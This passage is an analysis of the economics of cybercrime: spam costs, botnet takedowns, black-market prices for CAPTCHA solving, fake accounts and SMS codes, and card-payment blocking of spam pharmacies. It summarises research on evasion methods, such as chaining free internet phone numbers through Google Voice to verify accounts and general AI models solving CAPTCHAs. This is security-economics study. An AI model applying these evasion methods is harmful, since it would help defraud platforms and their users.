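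The result depends heavily on the assumption that each spam message takes five seconds of a user's time. People often recognise spam from the subject line and delete several messages at once. If each message took one second, the cost of user time would fall to $2.3 billion, the total to about $11 billion and the ratio to about 54. The estimate could also be too low, since a user who finds a real message in the junk folder a week late may have lost much more than five seconds. It also assumes that users' time is worth a wage, although most people delete spam in moments they would not have spent on paid work.

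It is also unclear whose costs the $20 billion covers. The Rao and Reiley abstract describes them as falling on American firms and consumers, but a passage from the article quoted in the New Statesman gives $20 billion as the worldwide total. If the worldwide reading is correct, both the costs and the revenue are worldwide, and the ratio of 100 does not need to be raised to account for other countries.

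The earlier summary gives a loss of $100 for every dollar of profit, but the ratio in the published article is based on gross revenue, which includes the cost of the pills and postage. By the split that Anderson and colleagues report, advertisers and programme operators together kept roughly 45% to 60% of sales, or $90 million to $120 million of the $200 million. That would raise the loss to roughly $170 to $220 for every dollar they kept, even before deducting what the spammers spent on botnets.

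The ratio omits any benefit to buyers. Chiao and MacKie-Mason (2012) argue that some people want to receive spam, and that spam which neither deceives nor attacks anyone is simply advertising. This argument has some merit. One research group placed hundreds of orders with spam-advertised pharmacies, received the goods in all but a handful of cases and found no unexplained charges on its cards. A Viagra pill that sold for several dollars from Pfizer cost those merchants less than ten cents from an Indian factory, so customers probably saved money, though at some risk to their health. If buyers' net gain equaled what they paid, the benefits of spam would double to $400 million and the ratio would fall to 50. The $20 billion cost would still far exceed the benefits, which is more useful to know than the exact ratio.

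### What one more million messages cost

An average of $100 per dollar earned is little help in estimating what happens when a spammer sends more. Kanich and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate for user time, because the researchers added their own test accounts to Storm's address lists and checked which messages reached the inbox. The last column below uses the same five seconds and $25 an hour.

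| Where a million pharmacy messages went | Reached the inbox | Cost of users' time |
|---|---|---|
| Hotmail | 0 | $0 |
| Yahoo | 17 | $0.60 |
| Gmail | 68 | $2.40 |
| A university department with a commercial filter | 1,310 | $45 |
| Mail servers that accept spam at the average rate, with no filter behind them | 238,000 | $8,300 |

The last row is an upper limit, since some of the servers that accepted Storm's messages filtered them afterwards. The test covered one campaign over a few weeks, and the department had set its filter to be slightly more permissive than usual, but the differences are far larger than any error these conditions could cause. The merchant earned an average of $7.86 per million messages. At a large webmail provider, an additional million messages of a familiar kind took up less than $7.86 worth of users' time, while at a provider without a filter they took up about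 a thousand times that amount.

Most of the 10,522 visitors must therefore have come from badly protected addresses. Kanich and colleagues found many small mail domains that seemed to have no effective defence. Each received little spam, but together they had a significant number of users. These domains kept the pharmacy campaign going, and their weak defences also burdened everyone else who received the same messages.

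Server and software costs scale differently from the cost of user time. Spam required mail providers to have more than five times the server capacity they would otherwise have needed. That cost grows with volume, though it falls when a provider can refuse a connection before it receives the message. Software is mostly a fixed cost, which a large provider can spread over hundreds of millions of users. Rao and Reiley think this advantage helped to concentrate email in a few large companies. The section on large platforms returns to Yahoo Mail's filtering costs, a rare example of such data from a large provider.

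Analysts often use vendors' revenue to estimate the cost of defensive software and services. Near their discussion of spam, Anderson and colleagues cite a 2005 market report that put worldwide revenue from "content filtering" at $1.31 billion. That category probably includes products that do more than stop spam, which would make the figure too high, but it leaves out the filters that companies such as Google build for themselves, which makes it too low. Nobody knows which error is larger. Anderson and colleagues also doubt that ending the trade in pills would save much of this money, because other criminals would take over the advertising channel and firms would still need their filters.

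An extreme case gives a rough idea of how much filters reduce the cost of spam. In 2008, spammers sent more than 120 billion messages a day. If each had taken a person five seconds to deal with, at $25 an hour, the cost would have been about $1.5 trillion a year. The cost would never have reached that level, because people would have abandoned email first and spammers would have had less reason to send so much. Kanich and colleagues note that filters led spammers to increase their volume.

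### Cents stolen, dollars spent

The indirect and defence costs of the new computer crimes were at least ten times what the criminals earned. Anderson and colleagues saw this as a reason to spend less on antivirus software and firewalls and much more on catching criminals.

They chose not to publish totals, but adding up their British figures shows where the factor of ten comes from. The scams, from phishing to fake antivirus software, took about $114 million a year from British victims, or a little under $2 per resident. The costs of botnets and other shared criminal infrastructure were as follows.

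| Cost in Britain | Estimate per year |
|---|---|
| Users cleaning up infected computers | $500 million |
| Companies' general defences | $500 million |
| Antivirus software | $170 million |
| Companies repairing flaws in their software | $50 million |
| Police | $15 million |
| Internet providers' clean-up | $2 million |

These costs come to about $1.24 billion, nearly 11 times what the scams earned and about $20 per person. But the two largest entries are guesses. Anderson and colleagues based the clean-up cost on an American consumer survey whose reliability they called "highly questionable", then cut the estimate sharply to be cautious. For companies' defences they used a worldwide figure of $10 billion, which they thought was probably right only to an order of magnitude. Without those two entries, the ratio falls from 11 to about 2. The scams' earnings are also uncertain, because $50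 million of the $114 million is for advance-fee fraud (the "Nigerian prince" letters), and the researchers said they had no real evidence for that figure. Society probably does spend more than the criminals earn, but perhaps not ten times as much.

Infected computers allow a comparison closer to marginal costs, because each additional infection added to the clean-up bill, unlike each additional spam message at a well-filtered provider. Anderson and colleagues estimated that about 100 million machines joined botnets each year. A criminal who paid others to infect them spent about 5 cents a machine and could earn at most about 50 cents a year from each. The estimated $10 billion worldwide clean-up cost works out to $100 a machine, so an owner spent perhaps 2,000 times as much to repair a computer as the criminal spent to take it over. Even if the clean-up figure is ten times too high, the owner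 spent 200 times as much.

Arresting criminals looks like a good use of money on these figures. It would stop the same people from infecting more machines, and the world spent only about $400 million a year on it. Anderson and colleagues argue that police overestimate the difficulty because industry statistics exaggerate the number of attackers, when a few gangs are behind many of the incidents. But they also note that criminals and victims usually live in different countries, and that Russia had not cooperated enough for the leading spammers to be arrested.

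Still, supporting the advice would take evidence that another million dollars of police work prevents more harm than another million dollars of antivirus software, and the British and worldwide totals don't measure that. Some of the clean-up costs remain even with antivirus software, and they would rise if people stopped buying it.

The 2019 repeat of the study also did not settle whether the advice was right. Anderson and colleagues gave the same advice again, but governments had not followed it. In the talk *Plus Ça Change*, co-author Clayton (2019) listed police budgets among the things that had not changed, and said that criminals still did not expect to be caught and were mostly right. Seven more years of similar costs would be expected whether the advice was correct but ignored or simply wrong. Clayton also put the cost of defence at about $100 a person, while the abstract of the 2019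 study gives tens of dollars. Such a large difference between co-authors suggests that these costs are known only roughly.

### From pills to invoices

*The Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, a Light Blue Touchpaper blog post summarising a new study, reported that by 2019 crimes against intellectual property were down, including the sale of patent-infringing drugs, the trade that Kanich and colleagues had infiltrated. It also reported that payment fraud had doubled in value but had fallen slightly as a share of all payments.

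Email fraud aimed at companies was growing much faster. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a supplier or a senior manager and asks an employee to send money to the wrong account. Clayton gives the FBI's figures:

| Year | Complaints | Reported losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 2,417 | $226 million | $93,500 |
| 2016 | 12,005 | $361 million | $30,100 |
| 2018 | 20,373 | $1,298 million | $63,700 |

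Some of the growth may come from better reporting, and victims with large losses are probably more likely to complain. Even so, the average loss in 2018 was about 650 times the average order in the Storm campaign. A criminal who can make tens of thousands of dollars from one message can spend a day on each victim instead of sending a million messages. If a filter blocks 90% of his attempts, he may just write ten times as many. Filters also have less to work with, because a request to change a bank account isn't sent out in a million identical copies.

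Counting only direct losses, the externality ratio for this crime is not far above one, compared with about 100 for spam, because most of what the victim loses goes to the criminal or the people who launder the money. The ratio is much higher for ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. It earned criminals about $16 million between 2015 and 2017, but Clayton thought the actual losses were several orders of magnitude higher, because a hospital or factory that cannot use its computers loses far more than the ransom.

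Criminals' income sometimes falls for reasons unrelated to defence. Worldwide losses from hijacked office telephone systems dropped from $4.96 billion in the 2012 study to $3.88 billion in Clayton's figures. Criminals had used these systems to sell cheap international calls to migrant workers. Ordinary calls became so cheap that criminals had little room to undercut them, and the remaining fraudsters turned mainly to dialling premium-rate numbers.

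## Black-market prices for fake accounts and solved CAPTCHAs

Researchers had to infiltrate botnets to learn what spam cost its senders, but other criminal costs are easier to find because sellers advertise them. A criminal can pay a specialist to get past a website's sign-up checks, and the specialist's price roughly measures how much those checks add to the cost of each additional account. Suppose a website makes every new user solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. If a service solves CAPTCHAs for $1 per thousand, the check costs a spammer a tenth of a cent per account.

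Black-market prices are a rough measure of what a check costs attackers, partly because they include the seller's profit. The owner of one CAPTCHA-solving service told researchers that half of his revenue was profit, so criminals who hired workers directly could probably have paid less. Prices can also change with wages and demand while the check stays the same.

### People paid to solve puzzles

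For *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010), Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues sent puzzles as customers to eight solving services over several months and signed up as workers on two of the sites that recruited solvers. Most of the workers seemed to live in low-wage countries, and their pay had fallen steeply.

| Date | Typical pay per thousand puzzles |
|---|---|
| 2007 | up to $10 |
| Mid-2008 | $1.50 |
| Mid-2009 | $1 |
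| 2010 | $0.75, sometimes $0.50 |

These figures are wages. In 2010, customers commonly paid about $2 per thousand CAPTCHAs, though prices at the eight services ranged from $1 to $20. At seven of the eight, 86% to 89% of the answers were correct, and the median answer took 14 seconds.

Pay fell because recruiters moved from Eastern Europe to Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam, where more people wanted the work than could get it. Websites were making their puzzles harder in those years, so the fall in pay does not show that CAPTCHAs were failing.

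Retail prices have changed much less since then. Jin, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *How Secure is Your Website?*, compared five services.

| Type of puzzle | Price per thousand, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Distorted text | $0.40 to $1.39 |
| hCaptcha (choosing pictures) | $0.60 to $2.99 |
| reCAPTCHA v2 (Google's picture puzzle) | $0.80 to $2.99 |
| FunCaptcha (puzzles that need some reasoning) | $2.00 to $3.99 |

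Success rates reached 90% in most cases. But three of the five services that advertised a price for FunCaptcha returned "unsolvable" in every test, so some of the prices in the last row were for solutions the seller could not deliver.

### Why software used to lose to people

In spam filtering, the attacker produces new disguises and the defender has to recognise them, which is usually the harder job. CAPTCHAs reverse these roles, because the website can easily produce a new kind of puzzle and the attacker has to build something that recognises it.

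Motoyama and colleagues calculated that a program that cost $10,000 to write and solved 30% of puzzles would have to solve 20 million of them, in about 65 million attempts, before it became cheaper than workers charging $0.50 per thousand. Programs seldom keep working that long. In December 2009 somebody published one that solved about 18% of the reCAPTCHA puzzles then in use, and by late January reCAPTCHA had changed its puzzles. Software with a low success rate is also easy to notice because it raises the share of failed attempts across the site. The service owner whom the researchers interviewed had tried software and called it "a big waste of time".

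By 2023 software had caught up with human solvers on common CAPTCHAs. The cheapest of the five services that Jin and colleagues tested advertised that it used no human workers. They concluded from its fast, steady response times that this was true. It solved more than 80% of the puzzles of most types.

General AI models weaken the website's advantage further because nobody has to write a new program for each new puzzle. In *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?*, Teoh, Lin and colleagues (2025) built a solver around such a model and tested it on 26 types of puzzle without training it on any of them. It solved 1,577 of 2,600 puzzles, or about 61%. A comparison table in Salman and Bicakci's *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (2026) lists its running cost as $2.40 per hundred puzzles. That is $24 per thousand, or 8 to 30 times what the 2023 services charged for reCAPTCHA v2. The table also includes programs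 that run on the attacker's own computer, with no fee per puzzle. The best of them averaged 84% accuracy across 16 categories of picture.

In 2025, general models still solved some types of CAPTCHA much more reliably than others. *COGNITION* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 18 types of puzzle. It estimated a cost of less than 10 cents per solved puzzle for types that mainly require recognising an object. On six other types, including adding up dice and clicking icons in the right order, the models averaged less than 20%, and each success cost 10 to 100 times as much. People averaged 93.3% on the collection from which these puzzles came, according to *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025). A later benchmark, *HLL* (2026), tested newer models on ten families of puzzle. On cluttered web pages, GPT-5.4 solved every puzzle in five families and between 22% and 64% of those in the other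 five.

Websites can still respond by switching to new puzzles. Wang and colleagues redesigned an easy animal-picking puzzle to require counting and precise clicking, and the best models' success rate fell from more than 95% to zero. However, *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?* points out that the advantage of switching used to depend on solvers being trained for one type of puzzle. A website now needs a puzzle that defeats every general model, and it will probably have to replace that puzzle when better models arrive. If the new puzzles are also harder for people, honest users will be worse off.

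### What CAPTCHAs cost honest users

*Dazed & Confused* (2023) estimated that people had spent 819 million hours on at least 512 billion reCAPTCHA v2 sessions, and valued that time at $6.1 billion in unpaid wages.

That is 5.8 seconds per session, or 1.2 cents if a person's time is worth about $7.45 an hour. In the same year, services charged 0.08 to 0.3 cents to solve the same kind of puzzle, so each puzzle cost an honest user 4 to 15 times as much as it cost an attacker. At $25 an hour, the wage used earlier for time lost to spam, it cost the user 13 to 50 times as much.

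This compares two marginal costs, unlike the $370 of spam prevention per dollar earned. It still understates the burden on honest users as a group, because they outnumber attackers. If nine out of ten people who sign up for a website are honest, the honest users together spend 36 to 135 times as much as the attackers, even at the lower wage.

The estimate also leaves out people who give up. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023) asked 1,000 participants to solve ten types each, and some started but did not finish. The researchers ran a separate study of how many users abandon a task when they meet a CAPTCHA, and warned that their solving times describe only people willing to solve one. A lost customer may cost an online shop far more than six seconds of somebody's time.

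At these prices, CAPTCHAs deter the least profitable abuse. Motoyama and colleagues calculated that at $1 per thousand puzzles, a spammer selling pills must send about 100 messages from a new webmail account to recover the price of the puzzle. At the $3.93 per million messages that a spammer on commission would have earned from Storm's pharmacy campaign, the figure is about 250. An operator can make accounts unprofitable by closing them before they send that many messages. The researchers therefore recommended using CAPTCHAs first and saving more expensive checks, such as a code sent by text message, for accounts that approach the break-even point. They reported anecdotally that Gmail accounts, which used to sell for about $8 per thousand, became hard to find at any price after Google began sending such codes to suspicious sign-ups.

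### Buying 121,027 Twitter accounts

Finished accounts are also sold, at a price that covers the cost of every check the seller had to pass. Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013), in *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, bought 121,027 Twitter accounts from 27 sellers between June 2012 and April 2013, with Twitter's permission. They spent just over $5,000, according to MIT Technology Review (2013). Prices ranged from 1 to 20 cents per account, with a median of 4 cents, and no seller raised prices by more than 3 cents. Sellers delivered 70% of orders within a day.

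Price differences between accounts show roughly how much each check raised attackers' costs. Accounts with a confirmed email address cost an average of $47 per thousand, compared with $30 for accounts without one. The email addresses themselves sold for $5 or $6 per thousand, so most of the $17 difference probably paid for the work of responding to confirmation messages. Phone checks added more. Sellers asked 45 cents to $1.50 for a Facebook account that had passed one, compared with 10 cents for one that had not. The researchers did not buy any Facebook accounts, and they warned that some of those offers may have been scams.

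Twitter's existing defences looked for bad behaviour, such as posting links to spam, and a new account has no history of it. Sellers kept accounts for a median of 31 days before selling them. Twitter eventually suspended only 8% of the purchased accounts that stayed inactive.

Thomas and colleagues instead used the purchased accounts as labelled examples of what each seller's software produced. One seller's program, for instance, built each user name from the account holder's supposed first name followed by random letters and numbers, and another's filled in the sign-up form in less than a second. For each seller, they wrote a pattern that combined the format of the names, the email provider, the sign-up steps, the browser details and the time spent on the form. When they applied the patterns to a year of sign-ups, they found several million matching accounts. The patterns caught 95% of the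 accounts the researchers had bought.

Twitter then suspended all the matching accounts that were still active. Only 0.08% of their owners appealed, and Twitter judged 93% of the appeals to be fraudulent too. That leaves about 58 wrongful suspensions per million, not counting honest users who didn't appeal.

The researchers bought accounts again from ten of the largest sellers right after the suspension, and once more two weeks later. Advertised prices had hardly changed, but many of the accounts no longer worked.

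| Purchase | Accounts bought | Already suspended | Cost per working account, at 4 cents each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after the suspension | 14,067 | 90% | 40 cents |
| Two weeks later | 6,879 | 54% | 9 cents |

Twitter's action therefore raised the real price about tenfold, and two weeks later it was still about twice the old price. Advertised prices did not reflect the increase. Buyers may not have paid all of it, since some sellers replaced faulty accounts within 48 hours and took the loss themselves.

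The quick recovery suggests that a single mass suspension mainly destroys the sellers' stock of accounts. They still had their software, CAPTCHA solvers and access to thousands of hijacked computers, so they only had to make new accounts. Thomas and colleagues recommended running the patterns at sign-up, to block accounts before sellers could stockpile them, and began working with Twitter to do so. But they had designed the patterns for past sign-ups, which sellers could no longer change. A seller who learned that his user names exposed his accounts could choose different ones, and some sellers had already changed their software twice during the ten months.

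### When phone numbers became free

The price of Google accounts responded more clearly to a change in the defence. In *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues followed 14 sellers of accounts that had passed Google's phone check, priced at $85 to $500 per thousand. They bought 2,217 accounts, all of which worked on delivery, and Google disabled 68% of them within a month. More expensive accounts tended to last longer, so dividing every price by the average survival rate would overstate the cost per surviving account for the expensive ones.

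During the study, the price of the cheaper accounts fell by 30% to 40%. The sellers had found free internet phone services that gave a number to anyone who solved a CAPTCHA. They could use each number to claim five forwarding numbers from Google Voice, Google's own phone service, and use each forwarding number to verify five Google accounts. One CAPTCHA therefore produced 25 phone-verified accounts. Between October and January, this method accounted for 60% to 80% of the phone-verified accounts that Google disabled.

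In January Google blocked internet phone numbers that people could get by solving a CAPTCHA. It also allowed only one account for each number from other internet phone services and some Indian and Indonesian phone companies. Prices returned to their earlier level. The researchers bought another 2,478 accounts in April. The internet phone company behind 80% of the earlier purchases accounted for only 12% of these, though some sellers had found internet services that Google had not seen before. *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (Iatskiv, Grier and McCoy, 2014) reports that the earlier fall in price was correlated with the abuse of free numbers and short-lived numbers from India and Indonesia.

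The size of the fall is also consistent with the cost of SIM cards, which sellers bought for $140 to $420 per thousand. If each card verified five accounts, the cards added $28 to $84 to the cost of a thousand accounts. If $85 was the price after the fall, the price fell by roughly $35 to $55, which is within that range.

The researchers recommend using prices as an early warning that a defence is failing. This case supports them, because the price fell when the phone check became easy to pass and rose again when Google repaired it. But it is only one case, and prices above $150 per thousand stayed the same throughout. Google also had to choose carefully which phone companies to block. About 59% of sign-ups through the main internet phone company were abusive, but the figure was between 1% and 9% for the Indian and Indonesian companies, so banning all their numbers would have hurt mostly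 honest users.

### A daily index of verification prices

*Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2025) describes the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index. The index continuously tracks the price of receiving one text-message code, which a buyer needs to register an account, for more than 500 platforms in nearly every country. The sellers run "SIM farms", banks of thousands of SIM cards or virtual phone numbers.

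According to the Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index's *Methodology*, the team identified 17 sellers, ranked them by web traffic, and looked for large ones that published both prices and stock. A script collects the figures daily, and the index averages the advertised prices, giving more weight to sellers with more codes in stock. Several sellers seemed to be reselling other sellers' codes, so there are probably fewer independent suppliers than sellers.

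For the year to July 2025, the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) gives these averages:

| Country | Price per code | Platform | Price per code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 |
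| Russia | $0.08 | X, Instagram | $0.10 |
| | | Meta, Grindr, Shopify | $0.08 |

The two halves of the table are separate averages, so a British TikTok code, for example, could have a quite different price from either 10 or 11 cents. Prices do not seem to have risen much since 2013, when the sellers Thomas and colleagues found advertised phone verification for 10 to 15 cents in bulk and 25 cents in small orders.

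The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification. That explanation is plausible, but because the two factors occur together, a comparison between countries can't show how much each adds. High local prices also give local users limited protection, because a criminal can register a Facebook account with a Russian number and use it to write to people in Tokyo. He needs a Japanese number only for services such as WhatsApp and Telegram, which show other users the account's phone number.

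The researchers also bought and tested codes. When they tried to register American Facebook accounts, one large seller's codes worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. Much of the difference came from whether the codes were sent to virtual numbers or physical SIM cards. Virtual numbers are cheap, but they often carry data that identifies them as virtual, and many platforms now reject them. Some platforms also ban the internet address used in a failed registration, which adds to the buyer's costs.

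The effect on real prices can be large. The following example uses invented prices. The buyer pays for every code, even those that don't work, and loses an internet address worth 5 cents with each failure.

| | Virtual numbers | Physical SIM cards |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised price | 10 cents | 26 cents |
| Success rate | 21% | 90% |
| Price ÷ success rate | 48 cents | 29 cents |
| Including lost addresses | 66 cents | 29 cents |

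The code with the lower advertised price costs more than twice as much per registered account. An index of advertised prices can therefore fall while the real cost rises, if platforms reject more virtual numbers and sellers cut prices to get rid of them. Even the cost per registered account does not reflect how long accounts survive, which the index does not record. Google disabled most of the accounts in the 2014 study within a month.

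### Elections and demand

The Cambridge team compared fake-account prices on eight large platforms during the 30 days before 61 national elections. Prices rose an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, but the team found no link between elections and prices on platforms such as Facebook and Instagram. The team thinks demand from people running influence campaigns raised the prices, because they need local phone numbers on the two messaging services but can use foreign ones elsewhere.

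If they are right, the increase does not reflect any improvement in the platforms' defences. Alternatively, platforms may check new accounts more strictly before an election, which would also push up prices. The index also records stock, but this may not separate the two explanations, since both predict fewer codes on sale. The increase was small in dollar terms. At the average prices above, a thousand Telegram accounts would have cost about $110 more than usual and a thousand WhatsApp accounts about $150 more.

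Fake engagement from these accounts also has a price. According to a NATO research centre's 2022–23 report, cited in the index's methodology, €10 bought 90,000 fake views, 10,000 fake likes or 200 fake comments. A comment therefore cost 5 euro cents, about 50 times as much as a like and 450 times as much as a view. The ranking makes sense because a comment needs some text and can draw a reply, while a view only has to be counted. These prices don't account for engagement that platforms later remove, or measure whether it changed anyone's mind.

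### Laws against SIM farms

In April 2025 Britain became the first European country to pass a law against SIM farms. The law had not yet taken effect when the University of Cambridge announced the index that December, but the researchers plan to use the index to track its effects. One sign that the law is working would be British prices rising above their 10-cent average while prices in similar countries stay the same. Russia has banned registering accounts on behalf of other people, and sellers stopped offering Russian codes in September 2025. Sellers based in Russia still offered codes for other countries, so the ban seems to have removed Russian numbers from the market without closing those businesses.

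None of these prices includes what phone checks cost the defender. Part of that cost is honest users' time. If reading and typing a code takes 20 seconds, that time is worth 14 cents at $25 an hour. A criminal pays less than that for a British code and about 35 times as much for a Japanese one, so the same check can favour either side depending on the country's phone market. But where photo-identification rules contribute to high prices, everyone who buys a SIM card also spends time complying with them, even if they never open an account on the platforms that benefit.

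## Attempts to raise the attackers' costs: takedowns, payment blocking, sender rules and computing fees

Google's stricter phone checks added a few cents to the price of a fake account. Defenders have also tried to impose much larger costs by shutting down the servers that run botnets, closing merchants' bank accounts and refusing bulk mail from senders who don't identify themselves. Some have proposed making senders do a small calculation for every message. Researchers can compare what attackers did before and after each attempt that went ahead, but these comparisons are rougher than a controlled trial because other things changed in the same months and some of the attempts overlapped.

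### Shutting down servers

On 11 November 2008, two network companies cut off McColo, a Californian hosting company, after seeing the results of a Washington Post investigation into its customers. Those customers included the controllers of six large botnets. The hijacked computers in the botnets stopped receiving orders, and spam fell by 70%, according to Google figures that CircleID (2009) quotes. Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009) reported that volume had returned to its old level by the second half of March, about four months later, and *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) also found a full recovery.

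Spammers recovered faster from later shutdowns. When another hosting company, 3FN, went down in June 2009, spam fell by 30% but rebounded in less than a month. After a third, Real Host, was shut down, spam recovered in two days, according to Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010). Google suspected that spammers had built sturdier botnets that sent less, or were holding back capacity to avoid exposing a new host. Spare capacity costs money, so the McColo shutdown may have raised spammers' costs permanently, even though volume recovered. The increase was probably small, because a spammer who lost one botnet could rent another for about $10,000 a month.

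The effect on defenders was also uneven. Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, studied a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. One of its checks refused mail to addresses that did not exist, which takes almost no resources. On some days before the shutdown this check stopped 900,000 messages, and afterwards it stopped about 50,000 a day. Blacklists also caught proportionately less. The shutdown therefore removed a lot of spam that was already easy to refuse, and a network that relied only on blacklists saw a smaller improvement than the headlines suggested.

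The takedown of the Rustock botnet in March 2011 had a longer-lasting effect. Microsoft's *Taking Down Botnets* (2011) describes a months-long investigation followed by a court case. Krebs on Security (2011) reports that US marshals then arrived at a hosting company in Kansas City with a Microsoft lawyer and an order to take control of the servers' hard drives. Worldwide spam fell from about 52 billion messages a day to 33 billion within a week, according to eWeek's *Spam Volumes Dip Slightly as Bagle Botnet Fills Rustock Shoes* (2011). A different company's figures, in CircleID's *Spam Levels Still Lower a Year After Rustock* (2012), show 150 billion a day before the takedown and 94 billion in early 2012. The second company's estimates are about three times the first's, but both companies found a fall of about 37%.

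The Rustock raid can't account for all of the fall in spam. Symantec's *MessageLabs Intelligence identified that global spam volumes fell by 33.6%* (2011) put the botnet's output at no more than 13.8 billion messages a day, but the eWeek figures, which come from the same Symantec service, show a fall of 19 billion. Another botnet, Bagle, also increased its sending and became the most active. Krebs on Security used Symantec's data to show that monthly spam fell from peaks of 6 trillion messages to just below 1 trillion, or from about 200 billion a day to 33 billion. Daily volume was already down to 52 billion just before the raid, so most of the decline from those peaks probably had other causes.

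Microsoft and its partners paid for the investigation and the lawyers, but the owners of the infected computers bore much of the cost of cleaning them. Microsoft counted 1,601,619 infected internet addresses at the time of the takedown and 421,827 that September, a drop of about 1.18 million. If each address represented one machine, and each repair cost the $100 implied by the worldwide estimate of Anderson and colleagues, the clean-up cost about $118 million. That total is very uncertain, and some owners may have bought a new computer instead.

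### Why a bank account is hard to replace

When a customer pays by card, the money goes from the bank that issued the card, through a network such as Visa, to the merchant's bank, called the acquiring bank. If customers dispute their payments and the merchant has disappeared, the acquiring bank has to cover the refunds. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) explains how banks protect themselves against merchants they consider risky, such as online pharmacies. A processor may charge these merchants 10% or more of each sale, compared with less than 2% for an ordinary shop, and commonly holds back a tenth of their revenue for 90 to 180 days.

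A pharmacy programme that takes $1 million a month would have $300,000 to $600,000 held at the bank, and could lose all of it if the bank closed the account after a complaint. The other things a spammer needs are much cheaper to replace.

| What the spammer loses | Cost of a replacement | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| A domain name | A few dollars, or under $1 in bulk | Minutes |
| 1,000 hijacked computers | About $13 to $125 | Available on demand |
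| A merchant bank account | Often hundreds of thousands of dollars in lost holdbacks | Days to weeks |

Few banks would take such merchants. In an earlier study, the same research group attempted 120 purchases from websites advertised in spam and traced the 76 that banks authorised. Three banks handled the payments for the sites behind more than 95% of the spam. Banks were therefore a bottleneck, because spammers needed them and had few to choose from. A single Russian company registered almost 40% of the spam-advertised domains, but hundreds of other companies sold domain names, so losing that one would have cost spammers little.

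### What happened when banks closed the accounts

In November 2011, owners of drug and software brands began to target this bottleneck. An investigator bought something from a suspect shop, usually for a few tens of dollars, and the payment record identified the acquiring bank. The brand owner then complained to the card network, which could fine the bank if it kept the merchant. In all but a handful of cases, the merchant's account was out of use within 30 days.

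McCoy and colleagues followed 40 programmes, 25 selling drugs and 15 selling counterfeit software, for about two years. They made 429 successful purchases and obtained details of roughly 170 complaints. Whenever an account was no longer used, they checked what happened to their next order from that programme.

| Next order after an account went out of use | No known complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
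|---|---|---|
| Same bank processed it | 36% | 10% |
| Different bank processed it | 45% | 69% |
| No later order succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints forced many more programmes to find another bank, which could mean forfeiting a holdback of more than $1 million, but they hardly changed the overall share of cases in which orders stopped altogether. That share combines two very different markets. Among software sellers, orders stopped after 6 of the 16 accounts that drew complaints, compared with 8 of the 44 that did not. Among drug sellers, orders were slightly less likely to stop after accounts with complaints (4 of 32) than after those without (26 of 141).

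McCoy and colleagues attribute the difference to persistence. One large software company complained about every programme and pursued each new account as it appeared, so a bank that accepted such a merchant could expect trouble within weeks. One member of a Russian-language forum wrote "The sun is setting on the OEM era" (OEM was the trade's term for pirated software), and a week later reported that all the programmes had closed. At least two had got around the complaints by removing that company's products and continuing to sell everyone else's. The drug market was larger and more profitable, and the complaints covered less of it.

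Drug sellers did suffer, though, and much of the damage came from their own countermeasures. To keep out investigators, merchants had to separate honest customers from undercover ones, and they made the same kinds of mistake as spam filters, including false positives that turned away real customers. Fourteen programmes telephoned customers to confirm orders. Others asked for a photo of a driving licence, a prescription or a card statement. After one programme introduced a photo-ID rule for new customers, an advertiser complained that only about 10% of his orders were going through. Some programmes served only existing customers, which meant giving up most of their orders.

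Other evasions were cheaper but riskier. Before Visa tightened its rules in 2011, about 90% of the drug purchases carried the correct business code. By the last two months of the study, about 70% carried a false one, such as the code for a grocery or cosmetics shop. One software seller took payments through the account of a Spanish car-rental agency. Banks closed such accounts quickly once they found out, and any brand owner or bystander could report them. Several sellers tried PayPal, Western Union or Bitcoin instead, but had little success because most customers wanted to pay by card.

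On these figures, a replacement account costs the attacker more than a complaint costs the defender, perhaps thousands of times more. The comparison leaves out the salaries of the people who handled the complaints, the rising cost of undercover purchases as merchants became more careful, and any costs to honest merchants. Visa's new rules required banks that took on high-risk online sellers to have $100 million in equity capital, which probably made it harder for lawful pharmacies to open accounts too.

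The measurements have other gaps. All the purchases went through Visa, and a refused order might mean that a merchant had spotted the researchers rather than lost its bank. A Latvian bank that several software sellers used collapsed in the month the complaints began, so some of them would have had to change banks anyway. The programmes that drew complaints were not a random sample. Still, one drug advertiser wrote that "Visa is burning us with napalm", and the operators told their own advertisers, to whom they had little reason to lie, that they were closing because they had lost payment processing.

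### Making bulk senders identify themselves

In February 2024, Gmail and Yahoo began to require bulk senders to prove that their messages come from the domain named in the sender line. Gmail defines a bulk sender as anyone who sends its users about 5,000 or more messages a day. The sender publishes a list of approved servers and a signing key under its domain name, and the receiving server checks each message against them. Bulk senders must also let people unsubscribe with one click and keep spam reports from users below 0.3% of messages. Google said later that year that unauthenticated mail to Gmail users had fallen by 65%.

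That figure measures compliance with the rule, and spam may have fallen much less. Authentication shows which domain sent a message, but a spammer can buy a domain and authenticate it. He can no longer freely use other people's domain names, such as a bank's, and he has to buy a new domain whenever the old one gets a bad reputation. In the Storm campaign, a spammer on commission could afford to spend $3.93 per million messages. If a $1 domain lasts for a million messages, it takes about a quarter of that sum, but if Gmail blocks the domain after 100,000, he has to spend $10 per million and loses money. The rule's effect on spammers therefore depends mainly on how fast the receiving filter blocks their domains.

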